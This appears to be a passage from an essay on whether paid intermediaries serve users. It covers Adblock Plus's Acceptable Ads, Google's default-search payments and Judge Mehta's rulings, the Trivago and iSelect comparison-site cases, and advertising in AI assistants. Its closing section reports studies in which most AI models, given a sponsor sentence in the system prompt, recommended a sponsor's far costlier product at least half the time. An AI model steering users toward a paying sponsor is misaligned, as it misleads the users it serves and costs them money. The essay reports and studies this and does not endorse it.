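A reader of Williams's 2016 post told Eyeo that it had a conflict of interest and needed to decide whether its customers were "users or ad companies". Williams replied that Eyeo wanted a compromise but that its service "comes first to users". In 2026, Adblock Plus' *Ads inside AI* warned the public about AI assistants that also answer to advertisers.

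Eyeo has a reasonable defense. It says that an advertisement must meet its criteria before any question of a fee arises, so nobody can pay to avoid them. Most participants pay nothing, and the fees support the engineers who maintain and monitor the list. A blocker that removed every advertisement would cut off the main source of income for many free sites, and Eyeo takes its share only from revenue that publishers would otherwise have lost. Users who object to the exceptions can switch them off.

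Eyeo also argues that this is what most people want. In its submission to the UK competition authority, Eyeo (2019) cites an international survey it commissioned, in which 83 per cent of internet users wanted to block only particularly invasive advertisements. It adds that Acceptable Ads users see just 7 per cent of advertising formats, compared with more than 80 per cent for people who rely on the filter built into Google's Chrome browser. (A format is a type of advertisement, so this does not mean that they see 7 per cent of all advertisements.)

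None of the studies discussed here found an advertiser paying to get around the criteria, so the claim about them holds up in its narrow form, but enforcement is looser than Eyeo implies. North Carolina State University's *Study Finds Flaws in Tools Used to Enforce Online Ad Standards* reports on a check of 10,000 popular sites in the programme. Of these, 991 ran at least one advertisement that broke the standard, most often because it was too large or covered part of the page. The researchers, Ahsan Zafar and Anupam Das, blamed exception rules that were too general, such as rules that did not enforce size limits, and suggested that advertisers might not know they were breaking the standard. Their tighter rules would have made 32 per cent of the 991 sites compliant, but would also have blocked slightly more legitimate advertisements.

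The claim also omits that a large advertiser's advertisements stay blocked if it meets every criterion but refuses to pay. If the criteria really describe what users accept, those users have no reason to want one compliant advertisement blocked and another shown because of a fee. The 90 per cent figure is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it counts participants rather than advertisements, and the participants who pay are by definition the ones with the most advertisements to show.

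Protecting publishers' income justifies having exceptions but not charging for them. Publishers would keep more money if a blocker admitted every compliant advertisement for free, though Eyeo would then need another source of income to pay its staff.

### Are the advertisements any better?

Acceptable Ads is supposed to give users better ads. In *Sheep's clothing, wolfish impact* (2025), Roongta, Jose and colleagues tested whether it does, working at New York University. In October 2024 they sent pairs of automated browsers to the same websites, one with no ad blocker and one with Adblock Plus on its default settings. Half of the 1,500 sites came from Eyeo's exception list and half from a general ranking of popular sites. The browsers simulated four kinds of visitor: logged-out visitors in the United States and Germany, and an adult and a 16-year-old in the United States who were logged in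 to Google accounts.

The researchers randomly selected 1,200 of about 18,000 usable advertisements. For each visitor, they took 150 shown with the blocker and 150 shown without it. Four trained annotators labelled each advertisement. It counted as problematic if at least two agreed on a fault, such as a deceptive health claim, a fake button, political propaganda or a gambling promotion aimed at a minor.

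| Simulated visitor | Problematic share, no ad blocker | Problematic share, Adblock Plus | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, not logged in | 23% | 40% | +17.6 |
| Germany, not logged in | 34% | 39% | +5.3 (not statistically significant) |
| Adult, logged in | 35% | 44% | +9.6 |
| Aged 16, logged in | 26% | 47% | +21.8 |

The average difference is 13.6 percentage points. Roongta and colleagues call this a 13.6 per cent increase, which understates it, since the problematic share rose by nearly half. The adult row is somewhat uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives the share for adults without a blocker as 44 per cent, not 35.

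These figures are shares of the advertisements that each visitor saw, and visitors with Adblock Plus saw fewer advertisements overall. A larger share of those were problematic, but if the blocker cuts the number of advertisements on a page by more than about a third, its users still see fewer problematic ones in total.

The rise in problematic advertisements came from exchanges that were present with or without the blocker. Among the 12 most common of these, the problematic share was 49 per cent for ordinary visitors and 67 per cent for Adblock Plus users. The exchanges that appeared only because of the exception list slightly lowered the overall share, so Eyeo does not seem to have caused the rise by admitting bad advertisers for money. Roongta and colleagues offer two explanations and cannot decide between them. The exchanges may detect people who use ad blockers and deliberately treat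 them worse, or advertisers may know less about these people and bid less for them, which leaves room for cheap and dubious advertisements. Einecke said in 2022 that Acceptable Ads impressions sold for 30 per cent less than average, which fits the second explanation better.

The audit compares Adblock Plus with no ad blocker, but a better test of capture is to compare it with Adblock Plus as it would be if nobody paid. Without payment, the large advertisers' exceptions would disappear and users would see fewer advertisements, so the money changes what the software does. Whether that harms users depends on what they wanted. Someone who is happy to support websites through modest advertising loses little, while someone who wanted no advertisements and never found the setting to turn off the exceptions is slightly worse off on every page. Roongta and colleagues cite an analysis of 150 Chrome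 store reviews, of which 139 expressed dissatisfaction with Acceptable Ads, though people who write reviews are not a representative sample of users. At worst, this is weak capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense.

Competition did little to stop the sale of exceptions, although users can see the advertisements that get through and can easily switch blockers. Several commenters on Williams's post said they had left or would leave, and one had switched to a rival, uBlock. A related free blocker, uBlock Origin, sells no exceptions, though Google's later changes to Chrome's extension rules made it harder to use there. The number of people who see Acceptable Ads still kept growing. Each unwanted advertisement bothers a user so little that most have little reason to look for the setting that turns them off, let alone another blocker, while Eyeo collects its share across hundreds of millions of people.

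## What do default-search payments buy from browsers?

Eyeo's income depends on a setting most people never change, and web browsers earn far more in the same way. When someone types a question into the address bar of Safari or Firefox, the browser usually sends it to Google unless the user has picked another search engine, and Google pays for that position. In 2021 it paid browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers more than $26 billion, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024). That was nearly four times all of Google's other search-specific costs combined. Apple, which makes Safari, received about $20 billion in 2022.

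These sums became public through *United States v. Google*, an antitrust case that the Justice Department and a group of states filed in October 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had used its default deals to maintain an illegal monopoly in search. The case is mainly about whether rival search engines had a fair chance, but the trial also produced a good deal of evidence on whether browsers still served their users.

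### How a revenue share works

A search engine earns money from advertisements on its results page. When someone searches for "running shoes", sellers of running shoes compete in a split-second auction for a place there. If the search came through a browser's default setting, Google pays the browser's maker an agreed percentage of the advertising revenue.

The $26 billion was about 18 per cent of Google's 2021 advertising revenue of over $146 billion. But Google shares revenue only on searches that come through its partners' default settings, which Mehta (2025), in *United States v. Google LLC*, puts at roughly half of all searches in the United States. If those searches also brought in half of that revenue, Google's partners received a little over a third of what their users' searches earned.

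Suppose a browser's users generate $100 million a year in advertising revenue for Google, and Google pays the browser's maker 40 per cent of it, or $40 million. A rival search engine earns half as much from each search because fewer advertisers bid on it. If the rival became the default and every user stayed with it, it would earn $50 million and would have to pay the browser's maker 80 per cent of that to match Google's offer. If a third of users switched back to Google, the rival would earn about $33 million and could not match the offer even by paying the browser's maker all of it.

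The gap between Google's offer and the next best one is so large that a browser would need a strong reason to refuse Google's. Many witnesses told Mehta that Google's partners "cannot afford to go elsewhere". The gap is also self-reinforcing, because a search engine with more users attracts more advertisers and can pay more for the next deal.

The arrangement gives the browser's maker a stake in search advertisements too. If the maker had its browser hide them from users, as an ad blocker does, it would reduce its own income.

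### Mozilla's dependence on Google

Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, might not survive without Google's money, though Apple would. Mozilla's accounts for 2006 show that search royalties made up 92 per cent of its revenue ($61.5 million of $66.8 million). In 2023 they made up 76 per cent (about $495 million of $653 million). Most of these royalties come from Google, and the rest from other search companies. Eric Muhlheim, Mozilla's chief financial officer, testified in May 2025 that Firefox brought in about 90 per cent of the company's revenue, and that about 85 per cent of that came from the Google deal.

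The share has fallen, but the amount has grown eightfold, and Mozilla's spending has grown with it. A provider in this position can't easily turn the money down. Muhlheim told the court that losing it would force deep cuts and could put Firefox out of business. Mozilla still has to pay its engineers, even though it belongs to a non-profit foundation and so has no outside shareholders pressing it to take the highest offer.

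### What Google's partners gave up

Google's partners agreed to make Google the default search engine and not to preload any other general search engine on their devices, in return for a share of the revenue.

Apple's restrictions were slightly different. According to the government's description, quoted in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Apple agreed for the length of the contract not to preselect another search engine for Safari's private browsing mode or offer different defaults on different Apple devices. A user who opens a private window has shown some interest in privacy, and Google keeps 18 months of a user's search history by default. A browser maker thinking only of that user might well have preselected a search engine that stores less, but the contract barred Apple from doing so.

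The payments also gave Apple less reason to build its own search engine, because it would have had to give up a large income that cost it almost nothing to earn. According to the court's 2024 findings, Apple had estimated that it would lose over $12 billion in revenue in the first five years after a break with Google. Apple might not have built a search engine even without the payments, since a good one is very expensive to develop and run.

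Sridhar Ramaswamy once ran Google's advertising business and later co-founded Neeva, a search engine funded by subscriptions instead of advertisements. He testified that the payments give everyone in the industry a very strong incentive to do nothing and "basically freeze the ecosystem in place". The renewals fit his account. Mehta found no meaningful rebidding when contracts came up, and partners mostly renewed without seriously considering an alternative.

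### The case that Google won on quality

Google, Apple and Mozilla all replied that Google is the best search engine and users want it. Eddy Cue, the Apple executive responsible for the deal, testified that Apple has to pick what is best for its customers, "and today, that is still Google". Google added that the government had produced no evidence that any browser developer, phone maker or carrier wanted a different default. Judge Mehta also called Google the highest-quality search engine in the industry.

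Mozilla could also cite its experience with Yahoo. In November 2014 it accepted an offer from Yahoo and made Yahoo the default search engine for Firefox users in the United States. Three years later it ended the contract early and went back to Google. Mitchell Baker, who led Mozilla, testified that Yahoo's search had let users down.

Cue's testimony is weak evidence on its own, because Google pays Apple $20 billion a year and he would recommend Google whether or not the money had swayed him. The Yahoo episode supports the claim that users prefer Google, but it also shows that a browser moved its users to a worse search engine under a paid contract and kept it in place for three years.

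A better way to judge the reply is to ask what browsers would do if nobody paid them. Mehta faced nearly this question when the government asked him to ban Google's payments. He concluded that, on the first day after a ban, most partners would probably keep Google as the default without payment, if only to avoid annoying their customers. If he is right, the payment did not cause Safari's main default, so that default does not count as capture under the test.

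Google had two reasons to pay so much for something it could have had for free. Rivals could bid too, and a browser might take a good enough offer for a slightly worse search engine, as Mozilla did. Defaults also strongly affect which search engine people use, even when the default isn't the favourite. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, is the default on Microsoft's Edge browser and gets about 80 per cent of searches there, but only about 6 per cent of all searches in the United States. Some of this difference is presumably because people who choose Edge like Microsoft's products.

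The remaining reason for the payments is that they restrict what the browser maker can do. Without the money, Apple could have used one search engine in ordinary windows and another in private ones, or tried a new one on the iPad first. The payments probably changed these smaller decisions much more than the main default.

### How much did users lose?

A paid default may do users little harm if the search engine they would have chosen instead is similar. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment to find out why people use Google. They had registered their design in a *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2024), which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

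The researchers recruited a varied sample of people who search the web on desktop computers. They required some Google users to actively choose between search engines. They offered others money to use Bing for two weeks, after which they could choose which engine to keep. They switched another group's default from Google to Bing and left people free to change it back.

| What the researchers did to Google users | What happened |
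|---|---|
| Required an active choice of search engine | Bing's market share rose by 1.1 percentage points |
| Paid them to try Bing for two weeks | 33 per cent of those who accepted preferred to keep using it |
| Changed their default to Bing | Many did not switch back |

Hardly any Google users left when they had to choose a search engine, so they weren't staying only because changing the setting was a nuisance. This supports the argument that people want Google. But they had chosen it without knowing Bing well. People who were paid to try Bing came to think better of it, and a third of them stayed with it after the payments ended. In a summary for ProMarket, a competition-policy publication, the researchers explain that Google is better, but users overestimate by how much.

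The third result, more than the others, casts doubt on treating a default as evidence of what users want. The researchers switched the default to Bing for people who had all been using Google and could have switched back in about a minute. Many stayed with Bing, which the researchers attribute largely to inattention. A browser maker could probably move many of its users to a somewhat worse search engine without their complaining.

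Allcott and colleagues then used a model to estimate that, if users had accurate beliefs and nothing hindered their choice, Bing's share would rise by 15 percentage points and the average user would be better off by about $6 a year. In a January 2026 revision, they estimate that removing these obstacles would double Bing's share.

Six dollars a year per person is a small amount, and in one sense it is an upper limit on what the default payments cost these users, because much of it comes from mistaken beliefs that people would hold even if Google had never paid anyone. Across 200 million people, it would total $1.2 billion a year, a small fraction of what Google pays its partners.

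There are two reasons to think the true harm is larger. First, the experiment covered desktop computers, but defaults have stronger effects on phones, where Google handles nearly 95 per cent of searches in the United States. Second, it compared Google with today's Bing, so it could not measure the value of search engines that nobody built because the best positions were already taken. Mehta found that the deals had kept rivals from gathering the data they needed to improve, and had discouraged investment in search for over a decade. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called the field the "biggest no fly zone" for venture capital. Users' satisfaction with Safari would not reflect this loss, because they can't miss products that never appeared.

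Some of the money also benefits users. It pays for most of Firefox, and Cue said that Apple would do less without it. Mehta thought that phones might become more expensive if the payments stopped. Most people get a free or cheaper browser and a good search engine that they might well have chosen themselves, which is at most weak capture. The losses fall mainly on people who would have preferred something else, such as a more private search engine, and on everyone to the extent that more competition would have improved search faster.

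### What the court changed

Mehta decided on remedies in September 2025 and entered the final judgment on 5 December. The government had asked for much more than he granted.

| Question | What Mehta decided |
|---|---|
| May Google pay to be the default? | Yes, for now |
| May it tie a payment for one position to others? | No |
| How long may a deal last? | One year at most |
| Must users see a screen that asks them to choose a search engine? | No |
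| Must Google sell its Chrome browser? | No |
| Do the rules cover AI assistants? | Yes, Google's own |

The ban on tying is probably the part of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) that helps users most. It applies to every device and every place where a user can search, and two iPhones of the same model count as two devices. Google may pay Apple to be the default in Safari, but it may not make that payment depend on what Apple does with Siri, with private windows or on another device. Any such deal must also let Apple and other browser makers promote rival search engines and AI products.

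If private windows account for 5 per cent of the $40 million a year that Google pays the browser's maker, switching them to a more private search engine could cost the maker the full $40 million under an all-or-nothing contract. Under the judgment, the switch would cost $2 million, minus whatever the other search engine pays. A maker that cares a little about its users might accept the smaller loss but not the larger one.

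Google had wanted to keep multi-year contracts that partners could leave each year. The government objected that Google could make leaving expensive, for instance by raising the revenue share each year for partners who stayed. Mehta agreed that only a fixed end date would give rivals a regular chance to bid.

Google's draft would have stopped it from tying Google Maps to the distribution of its search app, but not to the distribution of Gemini, its AI assistant. Mehta called this wording a "semantic head fake" and applied the same rules to both.

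The judge's refusal to require choice screens fits the experiment, in which requiring people to choose a search engine moved Bing's share by about one percentage point. Allcott and colleagues find that remedies work better when they get people to use an alternative for a while. The judgment encourages such use only indirectly, by ordering Google to share some of its search data with qualified rivals, which may help them build search engines that browsers would want to offer.

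Google owns Chrome, so it doesn't have to pay to be the browser's default search engine. Chrome accounts for about 20 per cent of searches in the United States. Mehta left the Chrome default in place because the government had never argued that it was illegal.

### Should Google be allowed to pay?

Mehta accepted that there were sound reasons to ban the payments, since Google could outbid everyone and continued payments might weaken his other remedies. He still refused, mainly because he expected a ban to hurt the companies that receive the money. If they kept Google as the default, Google would get the same searches without paying, saving tens of billions of dollars on Apple alone. If they chose a lesser search engine that did pay, they would earn less than before, and many users would switch back to Google anyway. Small browser developers might not survive in either case.

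He also thought the market had changed since the first trial. Investors had put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI products that could threaten ordinary search, and he hoped their makers could compete with Google for distribution. He is prepared to reconsider a ban if competition does not recover substantially.

Both sides appealed in early 2026, Google in January and the government in February. In arguing for a ban, the government told Mehta that the payments themselves keep the market closed. Without them, it said, browser makers would have to look to other search engines for income, rivals would compete for the vacant positions, and Apple might enter the market. It argued that some companies would suffer at first but gain from competition later. The government can also cite a principle Mehta accepted, that courts should resolve doubts about a remedy against the company that broke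 the law. He acknowledged that he could not predict with any certainty that the harms he feared would happen. Google's best answer is that courts may still weigh serious risks to companies that did nothing wrong.

Banning only Google from paying for default placement might well be good for competition, but the effect on browser makers' loyalty to users is less clear. Browser makers would earn nothing from the search engine most of their users prefer, and something from every other one. Mozilla, which needs the income most, would have a strong reason to choose a search engine for the money, as it did with Yahoo. The commission gap would remain but favour a different company. To remove it, a court would have to ban default payments by every search engine, and Mozilla would need another way to fund Firefox.

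### Paying to place AI assistants

Similar deals already put AI assistants on phones. Google has agreements with Samsung, Motorola and Lenovo to distribute or promote Gemini. Peter Fitzgerald, a Google executive, testified in April 2025 that Google had been paying Samsung since January to preinstall Gemini. Samsung receives a fixed monthly sum for each device and a share of the app's advertising revenue. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has partnerships with Apple and T-Mobile, among others.

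An assistant that answers when its user talks to the phone has a large advantage over one the user must find and open. Perplexity, an AI search company, persuaded Motorola to preload its app on new phones, but the app does not appear on the home screen, and users can't start it with a wake word.

So far, defaults have mattered less for assistants than for search. OpenAI estimated that it had about 85 per cent of the American market in December 2024, against 7 per cent for Gemini, and most of its users had sought out ChatGPT themselves. Defaults may matter more as assistants start to handle purchases and bookings, because assistants will then be harder to replace than a search engine. Even with search engines, inattention alone kept many people on Bing.

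The December judgment limits some of this. Google may not tie payments for Gemini to the placement of its other products, may not stop partners from offering rival assistants, and must renegotiate every year. But the judgment binds only Google, and only for devices in the United States. OpenAI, Microsoft or Perplexity could sign an exclusive five-year contract without breaching it, though general antitrust law would still apply. The judgment also covers only products that answer questions across a wide range of topics, so a specialised shopping agent would probably fall outside it.

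Samsung's deal includes the central feature of the search contracts, a share of advertising revenue. A phone maker with such a share earns more when the assistant shows more advertisements, or more persuasive ones. If it later has to choose between that assistant and one without advertising, it will have the same reason to prefer the one with advertising that Apple had to prefer Google.

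## How do commissions change what comparison sites show?

Google buys one position from a browser's maker and gets it for every search. Comparison sites also sell position, but separately for each offer, and some sellers pay much more than others.

Comparison sites are free for users and charge sellers, either for each click through to the seller's site or for each sale. Trivago, a German company that compares hotel prices, charges for the click whether or not the user books. iSelect, an Australian company that compares electricity plans and other products, earns a commission only when the user buys. Both have a commission gap whenever one seller pays more than another for the same customer.

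### Where the money can enter

Suppose three booking sites sell the same hotel room for $190, $200 and $210, and the one charging $210 pays the comparison site the most. The comparison site can favour it in several ways.

- It can rank the $210 offer first.
- It can leave out the $190 offer because that seller pays too little, or nothing.
- It can sort by "recommended" and leave the price sort to users who go looking for it.
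- It can print "Top Deal" beside the $210, next to a crossed-out $280 that was really the price of a better room.
- It can make sellers promise not to charge less elsewhere, so that a user who checks another site finds nothing cheaper.

The first four work because people look at very little of what a comparison site shows. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *How digital comparison tools treat consumers* (2017) reports a survey in which 51 per cent of users looked at only one to three offers. Of those who had used a comparison site in the previous three months, 41 per cent had neither re-sorted nor filtered the results. Some interviewees assumed the cheapest deal came first, and many described the sites as unbiased.

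That assumption about price was mostly right for insurance, flights and energy. The regulator sent mystery shoppers to 56 comparison sites and found that sites in those markets typically sorted by price or by saving. Most hotel sites sorted by "recommendation", an order that commissions can influence much more easily.

### How Trivago chose its top offer

The best evidence on how such a recommendation is made comes from a lawsuit that the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national consumer regulator, filed against Trivago in August 2018. Experts for both sides examined the company's algorithm and data.

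The case covered Trivago's Australian website from December 2016 to September 2019. A search returned a list of hotels, each with prices from several booking sites. One price stood out in large green type above a "View Deal" button. Three more appeared in smaller type, and the rest were behind a button marked "More Deals". Trivago's television advertisements promised "the ideal hotel for the best price".

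Justice Moshinsky (2020), in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V.*, explains how an offer reached the green position. Each booking site bid an amount that it would pay per click. Trivago dropped offers with bids below a secret minimum, so users never saw them. The algorithm then scored the remaining offers and put the one with the highest score in the green position. The score depended mainly on the price of the room and the payment per click, which Trivago adjusted by a factor that it said reflected the quality of the booking site's own page. The algorithm also used "gain", the adjusted payment multiplied by the predicted chance of a click. Gain is very close to the expected commission that the intermediary in Teh and Wright's model uses to rank its products. The algorithm did not consider free breakfast, cancellation terms or anything else about the room besides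 its price.

The experts studied listings from three dates in four cities. They agreed that in 66.8 per cent of listings, Trivago's top offer was not the cheapest. Their figures show that the price differences were often tiny.

| Price of the top offer, compared with the cheapest | Share of listings |
|---|---|
| The same | 33.2% |
| Up to 1% more | 29.9% |
| 1% to 5% more | 16.2% |
| 5% to 10% more | 9.4% |
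| Over 10% more | 11.3% |

On a A$200 room, the user most often lost A$2 or less, but in about one listing in nine the top offer cost at least A$20 more than the cheapest. These figures count cheaper offers that Trivago had dropped for paying it too little, which users could not have found on the site.

### Price or payment?

The experts disagreed about whether the price or the payment had more influence on the algorithm's choice. Bajanov, for the ACCC, trained a statistical model to predict which offers had won on the three dates. In his model, the payment per click accounted for 53 to 59 per cent of the explanation and the room price for about 1 per cent. Professor Parkes, for Trivago, changed the inputs and observed how the algorithm's choice changed. By his method, the price had more influence, at 46 to 60 per cent, compared with 34 to 45 per cent for the payment.

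Both sets of numbers can be right. Parkes compared the problem to renting a flat in his own neighbourhood, where flats cost about the same because nobody visits an overpriced one. In a model of which flats get rented, daylight would matter and rent wouldn't, even though renters' attention to rent is what keeps the prices similar. In the same way, Trivago's algorithm pushed booking sites towards similar prices, and the payment then decided between their offers.

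The judge did not choose between the methods, but noted that the payment was a very significant factor even under Parkes's method. He also doubted that "tie-breaker" was the right word when the top offer cost substantially more than the cheapest one.

The experts agreed that when a more expensive offer beat the cheapest one, it carried a higher payment per click 95.9 per cent of the time, and that the difference in payment explained the result better than anything else did. Parkes said the difference in payment "kind of has to be" the best explanation, since only price and payment made much difference to the score. If every booking site had paid the same, the cheapest offer would usually have won. This matters more to the question of capture than the experts' dispute does, because it comes close to answering directly whether the agent would have done the same without the payment.

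Parkes defended Trivago's choice of top offers on the grounds of quality. He searched the site on three days in 2019 and found 85 listings where the top offer cost at least 1 per cent more than the cheapest. In 87 per cent of them the two offers differed in something other than price, such as free cancellation or breakfast, and where the difference was statistically significant it favoured the top offer. He argued that a booking site with better offers turns more clicks into bookings and can therefore afford to bid more, so its bid gives the algorithm information about quality that it would otherwise lack. This is the favourable case from the economic models, in which the best seller has the most to gain from prominence.

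The judge rejected the inference because neither expert could see how booking sites set their bids. A site might equally bid more because it makes a larger profit on each room. Parkes also never estimated what the extras were worth, so we can't tell from his searches whether a free breakfast made up for the higher price. The inference may well be true of some listings, but Trivago could have tested it much more directly by including breakfast and cancellation terms in the score.

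### What the steering was worth

The court found that Trivago had misled consumers, and the Full Federal Court dismissed the company's appeal in November 2020 (ACCC, *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties for misleading consumers*). To help set the penalty, the ACCC and Trivago then agreed on figures of a kind that hardly exist for any other user-side agent. Moshinsky (2022) sets them out in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)*.

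| Trivago's Australian site, December 2016 to September 2019 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Clicks through to booking sites | 111 million |
| Clicks on the top offer | 104 million |
| Clicks on a top offer that was not the cheapest | 57 million |
| Extra income from those clicks, compared with clicks on the cheapest offer | At least A$53 million |
| Extra cost to users who booked, after cancellations | About A$30 million |

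Trivago's extra income is the commission gap added up over nearly three years, or roughly A$1 for each click on a more expensive offer. Among the booking sites that shared their data, about 3 per cent of clicks led to a booking. If that rate held everywhere, each person who booked through one of these offers overpaid by a little over A$20, before accounting for cancellations, and Trivago collected more than A$30 extra from booking sites for each such booking.

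So the sellers paid more for the steering than the users lost by it. They could do so because a booking site that wins the click gains the whole sale, whereas the user loses only the difference in price. Under the simple condition set out earlier, the A$30 million harm to users would not have outweighed Trivago's A$53 million gain, even if Trivago had valued its users' money as highly as its own. Only the risk of getting caught could have made up the difference.

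Users were unlikely to create that risk, although they could check with one click. In the first 13 months, people clicked on a top offer in 20.0 million sessions on the site, and the full list of deals appeared in only 4.7 million. Even a user who opened the list and found a lower price could not be sure that Trivago had passed it over. The site stored prices for up to four hours to keep its pages fast and fetched new ones when a user asked for more deals, so a cheaper offer sometimes appeared only because the prices had been refreshed.

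Other features made the top offer look better than it was. The crossed-out price beside it was sometimes for a more expensive category of room, so part of the apparent saving was only the difference in price between the two rooms. The court held that this was misleading as well.

### Was the penalty large enough?

The ACCC asked for at least A$90 million and Trivago suggested no more than A$15 million. Justice Moshinsky ordered A$44.7 million. He also barred Trivago for five years from presenting a top offer as the cheapest or most attractive when it was not.

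Whether the penalty should deter anyone depends on whether the gain is measured as revenue or profit. Trivago pointed out that its Australian business kept only 3.25 per cent of its revenue as profit, so the extra A$53 million in revenue had earned it about A$1.7 million. The penalty was 26 times that profit but less than the extra revenue.

The judge thought both figures were relevant and, with good reason, refused to ignore the revenue. Trivago spent about three-quarters of its Australian income on advertising, which brought more people to the site, so the money from steering helped the company even though little of it remained as profit. Trivago had many rivals and competed with them for users largely by spending what the booking sites paid it.

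The judgments leave open whether Trivago's senior managers set out to deceive people. The court found that the company had designed its algorithm and advertising deliberately, but doubted that the evidence could establish the ACCC's claims about the company's state of mind. Trivago apologised, but there was no evidence that it had compensated anyone. The penalty went to the Australian government.

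### iSelect and the missing plans

Trivago showed most of the offers but put the wrong one on top, while iSelect was missing many of the best offers. iSelect's website told people comparing electricity plans that they could find "the most competitive rates" from its range of providers. The ACCC sued in 2019. Its *iSelect in court for alleged misleading conduct* alleges that the company limited the plans it compared based on its commercial arrangements with retailers.

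iSelect settled, so the facts in Moshinsky (2020), in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v iSelect Limited*, are ones that the company admitted. Between November 2016 and December 2018 it did not compare every plan from its partner retailers and did not adequately tell users so. Some preferred partners offered cheaper plans through iSelect's call centre than on its website. No contract obliged retailers to give iSelect their best rates, and the company knew that they might be selling cheaper plans elsewhere. It did publish disclaimers, on separate pages that users could reach through links at the bottom of the screen.

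About 38 per cent of the people who compared energy plans on iSelect may have been eligible for a cheaper plan that the same group of retailers offered elsewhere. The ACCC's *iSelect to pay $8.5 million for misleading consumers comparing energy plans* also reports that iSelect's agreements restricted how many plans each retailer could upload, and that users could have found cheaper plans on Energy Made Easy, a free government site.

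The case proves that iSelect misled its users, but it is weaker evidence of capture than the Trivago case. Nobody showed that the missing plans paid iSelect less, or how much the 38 per cent would have saved. Retailers may have kept their cheapest plans off the site because they pay no commission on customers who come to them directly. If so, the commission still caused some of the harm, but by changing which plans retailers offered through the site rather than which plans iSelect chose to show.

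Of the A$8.5 million penalty, A$1.2 million was for a separate problem, a coding error that made iSelect quote some plans at A$115 to A$140 a quarter below their likely cost. 1,104 people bought one of these plans. There is no sign that the error favoured any particular retailer, so it wasn't steering, but it did make switching look more attractive, and iSelect earned about A$231,000 from those sales. A company has less reason to look for mistakes that bring in customers, and this one stayed in the call centre's software for 33 months, until the ACCC's expert found it during the lawsuit.

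### Contracts that fix the price elsewhere

A comparison site could avoid iSelect's problem by making sellers promise not to offer lower prices elsewhere. This promise, called a price-parity clause, brings the site's claim to show the best price closer to true, but it can also raise prices overall.

Suppose a home insurer charges £200 for a policy on a site that takes £50 in commission, and a new site offers to take only £30. Without a parity clause, the insurer could charge £180 on the new site, which would give users a reason to try it. With the clause, the policy costs £200 on both. The new site can't attract users by taking a lower commission, so the old one doesn't need to cut its own. Edelman's travel agents benefit from the same arrangement when an airline's own site charges the same fare as they do.

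The Competition and Markets Authority's *Digital comparison tools market study* (2017) expressed strong concerns about clauses that stop a supplier from charging less on a rival comparison site. The authority opened a case against one company because it suspected that the company's contracts might be raising the price of home insurance. If that suspicion was right, users would have paid too much even on a site that listed every insurer in order of price.

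### Would telling users help?

The Competition and Markets Authority had reviewers check 35 comparison sites. About two-thirds gave some information on how they made money, but only about a third said whether payments could affect the results. Some of the others may have had nothing to disclose. Travel sites were the least likely to explain how they made money. Only about a third did, and this was also the sector where hotels appeared in "recommended" order.

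The regulator wanted sites to say clearly when and how a commercial relationship had changed the results, but it did not want them to publish the commission on each product. It cited a 2004 experiment on mortgage broker fees by the US Federal Trade Commission, in which people who saw the broker's fee focused too much on it and too little on the interest rate, and chose worse loans. A Trivago user would probably have learned more from the words "a cheaper offer is available" than from the amount each booking site paid per click.

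The regulator also did not want to force sites to list every seller. A site that can refuse to list an insurer can bargain with it. Without that threat, the site would have less reason to invest and might have to show poor-quality suppliers. This argument has some merit, but it means that users have to know what is missing. In the survey, 30 per cent did not know how much of the market their last site had covered, and another 11 per cent believed, usually wrongly, that it had covered every seller. Voluntary accreditation schemes existed for energy and telecoms sites, but few users had heard of them.

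The public summary of the Competition and Markets Authority's *Digital comparison tools* (2017) advised people to check how a site had ordered its results and to try more than one site.

### What users got for the money

The same study was largely favourable to comparison sites. The Competition and Markets Authority found that many sellers spent less to win a customer through a comparison site than through their own advertising and sales staff. For those sellers, the commission replaces a larger expense, so prices can fall even though buyers, in principle, end up paying the commission.

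The sites also made sellers compete harder. Their users were considerably more sensitive to price than other buyers, and a search for home insurance on one of the larger sites typically returned more than 40 quotes. New brands could reach customers without first becoming well known, and Comparethemarket had added over 200 of them to its insurance listings since 2010. People who never used a comparison site also gained, because many suppliers offered the same deals directly. Among recent users who bought elsewhere, 44 per cent had used the results to negotiate a better price. An earlier investigation by the regulator had found that 70 per cent of households could save as much as £300 a year by switching energy supplier.

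Almost all of this was free to users, and probably fewer people would have paid a subscription to compare car insurance once a year. About 85 per cent of British internet users had tried a comparison site, and 96 per cent of recent users were satisfied. Their satisfaction is weak evidence about whether the sites steered them, but use on this scale suggests that sellers' payments funded something people valued.

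Trivago's own data support this. In about 86.5 per cent of listings, the top offer was cheaper than the average of all the offers for that hotel. Someone who went straight to a booking site picked at random would probably have paid more than someone who clicked on the top offer. Unlike the salesman in Armstrong and Zhou's model, who recommends the most expensive product, Trivago's algorithm gave real weight to price. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, the capture was weak. Trivago's users were better off than they would have been with no comparison, but about A$30 million worse off than with the comparison its advertisements had promised.

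## Do AI assistants favour those who pay their provider?

Trivago built an algorithm that weighed what each booking site paid it. The provider of an AI assistant can get a similar result by adding one sentence to the system prompt. When researchers wrote and tested such sentences, most models recommended the sponsor's much more expensive product at least half the time. None of the studies discussed here shows that ChatGPT, which has more than a billion weekly users, favours sponsors in this way. OpenAI sells advertisements but says it keeps them out of ChatGPT's answers.

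### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). It shows them to logged-in adults on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest subscription, which Fortune (2026) reported at $8 a month. The more expensive plans have no advertisements, and Free users can turn them off if they accept fewer messages a day. Each advertisement appears below the answer with a "sponsored" label. OpenAI says it does not place advertisements near sensitive topics such as health and politics.

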